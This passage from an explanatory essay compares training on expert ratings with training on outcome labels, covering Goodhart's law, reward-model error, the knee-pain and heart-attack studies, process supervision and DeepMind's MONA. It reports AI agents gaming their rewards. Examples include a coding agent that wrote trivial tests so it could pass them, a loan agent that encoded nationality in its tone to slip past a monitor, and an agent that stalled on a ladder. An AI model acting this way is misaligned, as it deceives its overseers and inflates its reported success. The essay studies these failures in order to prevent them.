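Copied sentences are usually true, which is a real merit. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each set, 26 were accurate in one and 29 in the other. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had not told them to penalize copying, but they did not think this explained why labelers preferred copies to summaries that people had written. They thought labelers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, because checking for copying let them work quickly.

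Both individual noise and shared bias show up in the project. On four-way comparisons of Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labelers 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Some of that disagreement is individual noise. The preference for copying looks like shared bias, because copies kept winning even though a majority of three labelers decided each comparison in the evaluation.

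Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. They wrote that success shows the model has fitted the ratings but "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about". People who were developing the method raised this objection, so it is at least as old as the practice of training language models on human ratings.

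### Goodhart's law

The best-of-100 example is a mild case of a general problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang examined when this is true in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They write a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, which is the rating equation with both kinds of error combined, and they mostly assume the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

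Which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur. A small change to the hospital example shows why. Suppose doctors judge 99% of patients perfectly, but one patient in 100 has some feature that leads every doctor to rate her 10 points too high. This error has a variance of 0.99, almost the same as the bell-curve noise above, so the correlation between rating and need is also almost the same, at about 0.71. The results of selection are very different:

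| Number of patients to choose from | Need of the chosen patient, perfect ratings | Bell-curve noise, variance 1 | Rare error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.50 |

With bell-curve noise, choosing from a larger pool always gives a needier patient. With the rare error, going from 10 patients to 100 makes the choice worse, because a pool of 10 usually has nobody with the misleading feature, while a pool of 100 probably has someone who is chosen for it whatever her need. With 1,000 patients the choice improves somewhat, because about ten of them have the feature and the neediest of those ten is chosen.

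The recovery happens because the error never exceeds 10 points. Some quantities have no such limit. Their distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as the level rises. City sizes and stock-market returns are the usual examples, while the bell curve is light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the strong form of Goodhart's law holds when the goal has a ceiling and the error follows a power law (a common heavy-tailed shape). Stricter selection at first improves the goal, then worsens it, and eventually does no better than choosing at random. By their rough rule for such cases, even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% may already do harm.

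That rule is easy to over-apply. When the goal is also heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If extreme value is more common than extreme error, the measure gets better under selection. If extreme error is more common, selection does cause harm, but in one of their numerical examples the harm began only at around the top one in four million. Hospitals don't select patients that strictly, but training a language model might come closer, because it searches a vast number of possible outputs for high scores.

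### Heavy tails and the drift penalty

The usual defense in language-model training is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, normally measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this defense can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then get arbitrarily high rewards with almost no drift, even though their outputs are no better than the starting model's.

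A model can raise its average reward by exploiting a reward model's error very rarely. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a string of nonsense at 1,000,000, and the starting model produces that string once in a billion outputs. If training raised this to once in 100,000, the average reward would rise by about 10, the KL divergence would be below 0.0001, and users would almost never notice a change.

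If the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, the result reverses, and easing the penalty keeps improving the outputs. So Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 outputs from a chat model scores that roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores on random strings were less clear but still compatible with light tails, and a direct search for high-scoring strings found no dramatically high scores. These results are mildly reassuring, but the search covered only a tiny part of the space, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error without proving it.

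A developer can also avoid this failure by capping a reward model's scores, much as a scale from one to seven limits the error in an individual rating to six points. However, a capped score treats very large gains and losses like moderate ones. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would lose its incentive to avoid a ruinous loss. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a different penalty, based on the Rényi divergence, also keeps reward from growing without limit for a broad class of reward distributions, although the bounded scores can still be wrong.

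### When the error depends on the value

Independence is the weakest assumption in these results. Raters do not make the same errors about excellent answers as about mediocre ones. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which ratings are right on average at every level of value and selection still fails. In their example, raters judge very good and very bad options perfectly, and make large but unbiased errors about everything within one standard deviation of the average. The very highest ratings then go almost entirely to middling options that got lucky. (They give the winner's value in the limit as 0. The algebra seems to give 1, the top of the middling range, but the point survives, since independent noise of the same kind would have let the value rise without limit.)

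They suspect that dependence also explains why other researchers have measured over-optimization in reward models whose scores look light-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and also finds that both the link between error and goal and the weight of the tail matter. In one of its cases, maximizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more severe case, in which the largest errors occur on the worst options and selection makes the result worse without limit.

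A system can also create the dependence by changing its raters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that asks a user whether she wants more or less of something, while her answers drift toward whatever she has already seen. They sampled 100,000 versions of the recommender and scored each with a measure that underestimated the drift. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but 986 on real satisfaction, where a score of 56,539 was possible. They say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real platforms. But it describes a danger for ratings in particular, because a system's persuasive writing can change a rater's opinion but not a patient's bill.

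### Objectives that leave something out

Raters may also miss part of what matters. A doctor reading a file may not know whether the patient has anyone at home to help her. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze objectives with this kind of gap in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. More of any attribute is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs.

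Their main example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best feed scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. A feed that maximizes only revenue and engagement scores about 7.07 on each of those and 0 on the others, for a total of 14.1.

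Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the system can trade whatever remains of it for something its objective counts. This may not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable, but their second theorem gives conditions under which it is. If pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually lowers people's well-being below any given level.

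The words "fixed" and "eventually" are important to that result, which concerns a system that pursues one unchanged objective to its limit. A hospital that picks patients once a year and reviews the results is in a very different situation. The theorem also applies to ratings only if raters ignore the missing attribute entirely. A rater who gives well-being too little weight has a different problem, though it may be no less serious.

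*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small reward for an intermediate step can keep a system from reaching its goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points but takes 50 steps each time, an average of 2 points a step. If raters also award 5 points for each step spent in some useful intermediate position, the system earns the most points by staying there and never reaching the goal. Doctors acting as raters could cause the same problem if they reward thorough testing for its own sake, when its purpose is a correct diagnosis.

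### When a proxy cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "hackable" if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective. An unhackable proxy is safe to optimize, because improving its score can never make the true result worse.

They illustrate this with a house-cleaning robot. Cleaning each room (attic, bedroom or kitchen) is worth 1 point. If the owner asks for only the attic and the bedroom, her request is incomplete but unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms overall. If she asks for only the attic, the request is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

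Their main theorem shows that if the system may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true objective does or treat them all as equal. This holds even if the choice is restricted to policies that already score well on the proxy.

Ratings can fail this test even when they put every option in the right order. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 2 and 3, and raters score them 0, 1 and 3. A model that always gives the middle answer has an average rating of 1 and an average true value of 2. A model that gives the worst answer half the time and the best answer half the time averages 1.5 on both. The second model is rated higher although the first is better. To be unhackable here, ratings would have to match the relative sizes of the gaps between true values as well as their order, and very few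 raters could claim to be that accurate.

If the system instead chooses from a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that there is a nontrivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, which holds only if the policies' patterns of behavior differ in more than one dimension. Neither paper shows that a developer's own ratings are such a proxy.

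Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and that developers should check the resulting policy before using it. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversals of any size, including ones that training would never find, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true objective is hackable if optimizing it gives a worse true result than the starting policy. By that standard, the noisy doctor in the best-of-100 example does no harm, since a need of 1.77 is far better than the 0 that picking at random would give.

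### The defender's reply

These theorems all apply to outcome labels as much as to ratings. They show that ratings don't escape the proxy problem, but they give no reason to prefer bills. A defender can therefore grant that a rating is a proxy and argue that it is a better kind. A bill tracks need only while access to care stays equal, whereas a doctor who rates need is at least trying to answer the builders' question. If a region loses its specialists, a competent doctor can account for that. In terms of the equation, the defender expects $b_i$ to stay small in new circumstances and under selection, where an outcome label's error would grow.

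Zhu and colleagues give a version of this idea a precise form, though they count human preferences as proxies. They compare an experienced doctor, whose decisions are scarce, with a student doctor, whose decisions are plentiful. The student's decisions are worth learning from if four conditions hold:

- The student treats two patients alike exactly when the experienced doctor would.
- Every kind of response the experienced doctor gives is one that the student also gives to somebody.
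- The student's responses vary in a limited number of ways.
- Patients whom the student treats almost alike do not need very different treatment from the expert.

Under these conditions, a model can learn most of what it needs from the student and then learn a correction from relatively few expert decisions. This works even if the student is wrong about every patient, as long as the errors are systematic. Medical bills fail the first condition, because two equally sick people can have very different bills. Zhu and colleagues think student doctors could plausibly meet that condition, and crowd workers without medical training probably would not. So the reply works best for expert ratings and gives little support to ratings from whoever is available. It also depends on the expert's decisions being correct, which the critics dispute.

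Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a second reason for hope. They prove that a system can keep improving people's lives if someone regularly updates its objective to cover the attributes that matter most at that moment, as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Fresh ratings are a natural way to make these updates, since a rater can start marking down a feed that has become monotonous, provided the monotony is visible in what she is shown.

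The copying result counts against the reply, because labelers asked about the quality of a summary seem to have judged it partly by looking for copied text. Even when a question is about the target, the person answering may rely on a cue that only correlates with it. Whether competent raters do this less often than outcome labels diverge from the target is an empirical question, and the best-of-100 example suggests a way to test it.

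Researchers could again use fresh clinical examinations as the independent measure of need, and choose a rating and an outcome label that each have a correlation of 0.71 with it among ordinary patients. Without this matching, the rating might do better simply because it is more accurate on average. They would then take many groups of 100 patients, pick the top patient in each group by each label, and examine those patients. If the errors were bell-shaped and independent of need, both sets of patients would average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in need. A lower average would indicate that the errors are rare and large, or related to need. The defender predicts that the rating will have a smaller shortfall than the outcome label, and that the gap between them will widen when researchers repeat the test in regions where access to care is different. If the rating had just as large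 a shortfall, asking about the target would have given no advantage under selection.

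## The case for better outcome measures instead of expert judgment

Other developers would keep outcome labels and look for better ones, as the manufacturer of the health-cost algorithm did when it replaced its cost label. They distrust expert ratings because experts make systematic mistakes, and a model trained to predict their verdicts learns those mistakes too. They expect the shared bias $b_i$ in the rating equation to be large. They also think a good record of what happened to people can reveal this bias, which a second expert's opinion often can't.

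### Learning from patients' pain

In knee osteoarthritis, the cartilage in the joint wears away. Radiologists commonly grade the disease from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress. It might also come from damage that the X-rays show but the scale misses, since doctors developed the scale decades ago in white British populations.

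Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested this second explanation by training a neural network to predict patients' own reports of pain from their knee X-rays. Their data covered 4,172 people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person had up to five visits, and the researchers treated each knee separately, which gave 36,369 observations. The pain score ran from 0 to 100 and combined answers about how often the knee hurt and how badly it hurt during activities such as straightening it. The team developed the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

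They then compared the pain of Black patients with that of everyone else, before and after adjusting for severity. They did the same for lower-income patients and for those without a college degree.

| Adjusting for | Racial gap in pain (points) | Share of racial gap explained | Share of income gap explained | Share of education gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 | – | – | – |
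| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% | 32% | 30% |

The reasoning behind the test, according to slides on the study from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, is that if an image of the knee predicts the pain, then the pain is in the knee. Every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' readings, according to the same slides, but X-rays paired with patients' pain are much harder to find. The better outcome measure therefore took more effort to collect than the expert's grade.

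The comparison favors the network somewhat, because the researchers both trained and judged it on pain. Even so, it explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, against 10% for the radiologists' grades. Its advantage on the racial gap was much larger, and its finer scale wasn't the reason. When the team sorted the predictions into five groups matching the sizes of the radiologists' five grades, the two agreed on only 49% of knees, and the network's groups still explained 4.5 times as much of the racial gap. A more independent test would be whether patients whom the network rates as severe benefit from surgery, but the team could only simulate who might qualify for a knee replacement. Using the network's measure instead of the radiologists' doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify, from 11% to 22%.

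Two details of the training qualify this result. The network's main task was to predict pain, but the team also trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade itself, to steer it toward medically meaningful features. Expert readings therefore helped train a model that improved on them. The mix of patients also mattered. A network trained without Black patients explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse groups averaged 4.9 times as much.

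As a check on their method, the team also trained the same kind of network to predict the radiologists' grades, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in those grades. A network that matches the radiologists this closely would presumably miss most of what they missed.

### Is reported pain an outcome or a judgment?

Patients who fill in a pain questionnaire report what they have felt, not whether they need surgery or deserve it more than someone else. Their answers are therefore descriptive labels, and it seems reasonable to count them as outcome labels for pain, even though a pain score, like a rating, records a person's answer.

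Patients' pain reports can still be biased. Two people with the same pain may describe it differently, and if one group tends to give higher numbers for the same pain, part of the gap between groups reflects how people report pain. Using X-rays filters out some of this bias, because the network can only learn reporting differences that correlate with something visible in the image. Race might be visible in an X-ray. However, the network's predictions tracked pain almost as strongly after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education.

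Someone who favors training on evaluative judgments could accept all of this. The radiologists were grading visible damage and the patients were describing pain, so the study mostly shows the value of asking the right question and asking someone who knows the answer. A doctor who had examined the patients and rated their need for surgery might have done at least as well as the network. Still, the study shows how much an established expert scale can miss, and that adding more radiologists who use the same scale would not have revealed the problem.

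### Whom doctors test for heart attacks

Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack, and the patients' later health gives some evidence of whether the doctors chose well. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict each patient's probability of a heart attack, then looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions didn't match the predicted risk. A mismatch might be a mistake, or the doctor might have had information the model lacked. To tell these apart, they looked at the patients' health outcomes.

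They found that doctors test patients whose risk is predictably low and who don't benefit. Doctors also leave some high-risk patients untested. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk on the same work, Obermeyer (2023) says up to 90% of tests are wasted and proposes giving some of them to these high-risk patients instead. A hospital could correct for excess caution with a stricter rule for ordering tests, but that wouldn't fix doctors' mistakes in ranking patients by risk. A model trained on doctors' decisions would learn the same faulty ranking, however many decisions it saw.

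Copying doctors is sometimes reasonable. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) describes a Google algorithm that diagnoses complications of diabetes from photographs of the retina at least as accurately as physicians do. Physicians make that diagnosis by looking for damage in the retina itself, so their readings are probably close to the target. An emergency doctor has to infer a blocked artery from indirect signs, which leaves more room for errors that an algorithm could copy.

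### Why a copy can beat the expert

By the 1960s, psychologists were building models of experts, and they found that the models often did better than the experts. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguishes two kinds of linear model, both of which add up weighted pieces of information. An actuarial model gets its weights from outcomes, while a bootstrapping model gets them from a judge's predictions and so can be built without outcomes. Dawes reports that both kinds had outperformed human judges.

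The best-known test of bootstrapping, Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), reanalyzed data on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed, using only the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from 11 of those scores. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the patients' diagnoses.

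| Method | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 86% of cases. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time. The last row slightly overstates its formula's accuracy, because the formula was tested on the same patients used to fit it, but a simpler actuarial formula reached 0.44.

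An equation that Goldberg takes from earlier research shows where the improvement comes from. Let $r_a$ be the judge's correlation with the diagnosis and $r_m$ the correlation for the judge's formula:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \qquad\qquad r_m = G\,R_e$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ measures how well the judge's formula predicts the judge's own ratings. $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it is high when the judge gives each score about the right weight. $C$ reflects any skill that a linear formula can't capture, such as noticing an informative combination of scores.

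On average, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The formula therefore scores $0.68 \times 0.46 \approx 0.31$. The psychologist scores only 77% of that, about 0.24, because she applies her own weights inconsistently. Her extra skill adds back about 0.05, which brings her to about 0.29, slightly below the formula.

But the copy keeps the judge's $G$. If she gives a score too much weight, so does her formula. The same thing happens with any model that learns from ratings. With plenty of data, its prediction for cases with the information $x$ approaches

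$$E[r \mid x] = E[v \mid x] + E[b \mid x]$$

where $r$ is the rating, $v$ the true value and $b$ the shared bias. The individual noise averages out to zero, but any bias that the inputs can predict remains. Suppose doctors rate a patient's need one point too low whenever her file shows missed appointments. The model will learn to subtract that point, and it will do so more consistently than the doctors did. Goldberg quotes a similar warning from 1965, that judges who share a misconception will pass it on to their model.

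His data suggest that the psychologists shared much of their error. Averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists made them much more consistent, which is why fitting a formula to the average didn't help further, but $G$ rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each psychologist had misjudged the weights differently, averaging should have brought $G$ much closer to 1. Fitting a formula to diagnoses corrected errors that another 29 psychologists would probably have repeated.

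*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports that, for graduate students, a formula giving equal weight to test scores, grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgment. Equal weights also beat weights that researchers had fitted to outcomes in half the sample. This makes the success of bootstrapping weaker evidence of experts' skill, because a formula may do well without learning anything from their particular weights. People still need some expertise to choose the inputs and to know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

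### Predict first, apply preferences afterwards

A doctor who writes "test this patient" is combining an estimate of the patient's risk with a view about how bad it would be to miss a heart attack. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that developers should usually separate the two by training the model to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Users then apply their preferences when they decide what to do.

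For a choice between acting and not acting, the decision rule is simple. Let $q$ be the probability of a heart attack, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a needless test and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed heart attack. Testing has the lower expected cost when

$$q \ \geq\ \tau = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a heart attack, and her hospital considers a missed heart attack 12 times as bad as a needless test. The threshold $\tau$ is 1/13, or 7.7%, so the hospital should test her. If a needless test counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.9 with the test and 1.2 without it. If new evidence about the dangers of the test leads the hospital to consider a missed heart attack only six times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/7, or 14.3%, and the expected harm of not testing falls to 0.6, so the hospital should not test her.

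When a hospital's preferences change, it doesn't have to retrain a risk model that was trained on patient outcomes, because the patients' risk hasn't changed. If the hospital had trained the model on doctors' verdicts, the old preferences would be mixed into every label, and doctors might have to judge the cases again.

A developer could instead build the preferences into training by penalizing missed heart attacks 12 times as heavily as false alarms. In theory this leads to the same decisions. Gans objects that it can also change what the model learns, because real training limits how complex a model can become. Suppose ordinary training separates patients into two equal groups with risks of 2% and 10%. If weighted training makes the model sort them less cleanly, its two groups might have risks of 5% and 7%. Both are below the 7.7% threshold, so the hospital tests nobody, and adjusting the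 threshold later can't recover the lost distinction. Gans proves that under certain conditions, training without preferences is at least as good for every such decision, however the two errors are weighted.

Those conditions are demanding. The outcome must have two possible values, and the models under comparison must differ along a single scale of how informative they are. The size of the weights also matters. The hospital could express the same 12-to-1 preference with weights of 12 and 1, or with weights of 1 and 1/12. Gans's main condition holds for the smaller weights but fails for the larger ones, which strengthen the incentive to learn fine distinctions and so might produce a more informative model. His result is best read as showing one way that weighted training can go wrong, and a developer can check for it by comparing the spread of calibrated predictions from the two methods.

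The argument also assumes that people can use probabilities well. Gans cites a study of radiologists who received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode them with less accurate judgments of their own. When people have limited attention, a less informative model with the preferences built in can lead to better decisions. But a hospital could keep the more informative model and show doctors a plain recommendation without changing the model's training.

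Gans extends the idea to language models. Training on human ratings builds one weighting of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness into the model. This works well if the reward model is accurate and the weighting stays the same. If users later want a different balance, the trained model may rarely produce answers that suit them. A developer could instead keep a model that produces varied answers, generate several, and select among them using the current weighting. Gans's proof compares the trained model with an ideal selector that always finds the best possible answer, so it overstates the benefit of choosing among a handful. Selection also requires a scorer that estimates whether an answer is acceptable, and training one usually requires human judgments.

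### Where outcomes run out

That problem is common outside language models. People can record the consequences of a court sentence or a piece of advice, but those consequences don't settle whether the sentence was fair or the advice sound. Even the classic studies of expert error used judgments as their "outcomes". Goldberg's psychologists were trying to predict a diagnosis, which is another clinician's conclusion, and the admissions formula predicted faculty ratings. These studies show that simple formulas can predict a later or better-informed judgment more accurately than an expert with less information. They don't show that developers can do without judgments, and a developer who uses both outcomes and judgments as labels still has to decide which to trust when they disagree.

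Choosing an outcome measure also takes judgment. Even for a heart attack, which seems like a plain fact, Obermeyer asks which variable an AI system should predict. It could be troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, or a characteristic change in the heart's electrical trace. He suggests asking what data researchers would collect if they had unlimited money. This is good advice for heart attacks, but it helps less with fairness, where a lack of money isn't what makes measurement difficult.

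Outcomes may also be visible only for people someone has selected. A hospital gets test results only for patients it tests, and a bank sees repayment only from people it lends to. A model trained on these records estimates $E[Y \mid x, \text{selected}]$, but the developer wants $E[Y \mid x]$.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients have identical-looking files. Doctors see the patients in person and test the 200 who look most unwell. Of these, 40 (20%) are having a heart attack, compared with 20 (2.5%) of the 800 untested patients. The true rate for this kind of file is 6%, but a model trained on test results will predict 20%. At the hospital's original threshold of 7.7%, it would recommend testing all 1,000, although the doctors had divided them correctly. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's use of later health outcomes helps, because a heart attack can be recorded even if the patient was never tested.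 Employers have no such check, because they never see how rejected applicants would have done the job.

Selection also weakens the admissions result. Only students who enrolled could receive a later faculty rating, and the committee had helped to choose them. Suppose the committee's judgments correlated 0.5 with later success among all applicants, both followed bell curves, and it admitted the top tenth. The correlation among admitted students would then be only about 0.23, because the committee would have rated them all similarly high. The observed 0.19 may therefore greatly understate the committee's skill. Selection probably lowered the equal-weight formula's correlation less, since the committee didn't use that formula to choose students.

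A further difficulty arises when a system can influence how its success is recorded. Automatic scores are appealing outcome labels because they cost little and involve no rater who might be biased or tired. But passing a test doesn't show that a program works if the system had an easier way to pass than writing a working program. The knee network couldn't change how much anyone's knee hurt, but an agent that writes software may be able to change the tests themselves. Its developer therefore has to protect the scoring process as well as choose a good measure.

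## The case for using judgments within limits

Some researchers use expert judgments in training without trusting them in every case. They accept that experts make systematic mistakes and that outcome records can be incomplete or easy to manipulate. They consider a judgment useful evidence about the target, provided that developers restrict how they use it in training. Developers can limit how much of a task one rating covers, which cases experts label, or how long a system trains before experts review its work again.

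### Rating the steps

When a task takes several steps, a developer can score the final result or rate each step. Rating the steps is called process supervision. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, who proposed it in 2022 as more detailed feedback that encourages good working methods, and to Hunter Lightman and colleagues, who studied it further in 2023. The approach suits experts because a doctor, for example, can often say whether a scan is a sensible next step long before anyone knows how the patient will fare.

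But a doctor who calls a scan sensible is mostly thinking about what it will lead to, which causes problems if the training procedure adds up her ratings. Suppose an AI agent has all the test results it needs for a patient. It can either give the correct diagnosis, which is worth 1 point and ends the task, or review the results again. Having the results is worth nothing in itself. A reward that arrives one step later counts 95% as much (a discount of 0.95), so an expert who looks ahead to the diagnosis rates the position "all results in hand" at 0.95 and the diagnosis at 1.

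| What the agent does | Discounted sum of ratings | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the results for ever | 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19 | 0 |
| Gives the diagnosis | 0.95 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.90 | 0.95 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of ratings never gives a diagnosis, because the developer mistakenly treated the expert's forecast of future reward as reward received now and counted it again at every step. The expert's 0.95 correctly rates how promising the position is. An agent that moves to the best-rated next position compares 1 with 0.95 and gives the diagnosis.

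In reinforcement learning, the reward of a position is what it is worth in itself, and its value (a narrower use of the word than Chang's) also includes everything it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* defines a degree of confusion between the two, $\beta$, which runs from 0 to 1. Apart from changes of scale, the learned reward is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V$ the value. In the diagnosis example, the position with all results in hand then gets a rating of $0.95\beta$. Reviewing for ever earns $19\beta$, and giving the diagnosis earns $0.95\beta+0.95$. Reviewing wins as soon as $\beta$ exceeds 1/19, so it is enough for about 5% of the expert's foresight to leak into the reward.

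Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices can mix in far more than 5%. Suppose raters compare short clips of an agent's behavior, and their choices reflect both the rewards in each clip and the value of the position where it ends. The developer, however, fits the Bradley-Terry formula as if only the rewards counted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that if each comparison is between two single moves from the same starting position, and the comparisons link all the positions, then the learned "reward" is the value plus a constant, so $\beta$ is 1. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

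*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a real agent that got stuck this way. The agent was trained on people's comparisons of gameplay clips from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

The damage is greatest when an agent can reach its real goal only rarely but can stay in a promising position on the way. But the theorem about slight confusion covers only one example with three positions, and by the paper's own account, its exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings.

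Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, propose a different model of how people choose. It gives a clip $h$, which passes through positions $s_0$ to $s_T$, a score $U(h)$ made up of its rewards plus the value of its last position:

$$U(h)=V(s_T)+\sum_{t<T} r(s_t),\qquad P(h \succ h')=\sigma\big(U(h)-U(h')\big)$$

The developer can learn $r$ and $V$ separately from the same choices and then train the agent on $r$ alone. This requires comparisons in which the choice depends on $r$ as well as $V$. If both clips are single moves from the same position, the reward terms cancel and the choice depends only on $V$.

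An expert's forecast also depends on her beliefs about how the world works. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that standard methods can treat a rater's misconception as a preference. If the test results were too poor to support a diagnosis, an expert who didn't know this would still rate them 0.95, and choosing the best-rated next step would not correct her error.

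### MONA

Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) turns the habit of choosing the best-rated next step into a training method. The agent learns to pick the action $a$ that scores highest now:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\big[\,r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards the agent can expect from all later steps. In MONA, the incentive to plan comes only from the overseer's approval, so an action that sets up later reward hacking gets no extra reward unless the overseer approves of it.

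MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments, giving both methods the same ratings. Any difference in results therefore came from how each method used the ratings in training.

In the coding environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a simple programming problem and then wrote a program. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It scored well in training but badly on separate high-quality tests.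 The MONA model had lower training scores but did better on the separate tests, because its training did not reward it for writing tests that made the next step easier.

In the loan environment, a model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through tone. For example, it described the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than the identical finances of a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent reached roughly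 the best score possible without using nationality.

The monitor contributed little to this result. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its wording. The researchers suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. The loan experiment is therefore better evidence for short-sighted optimization than for the usefulness of an overseer's ratings.

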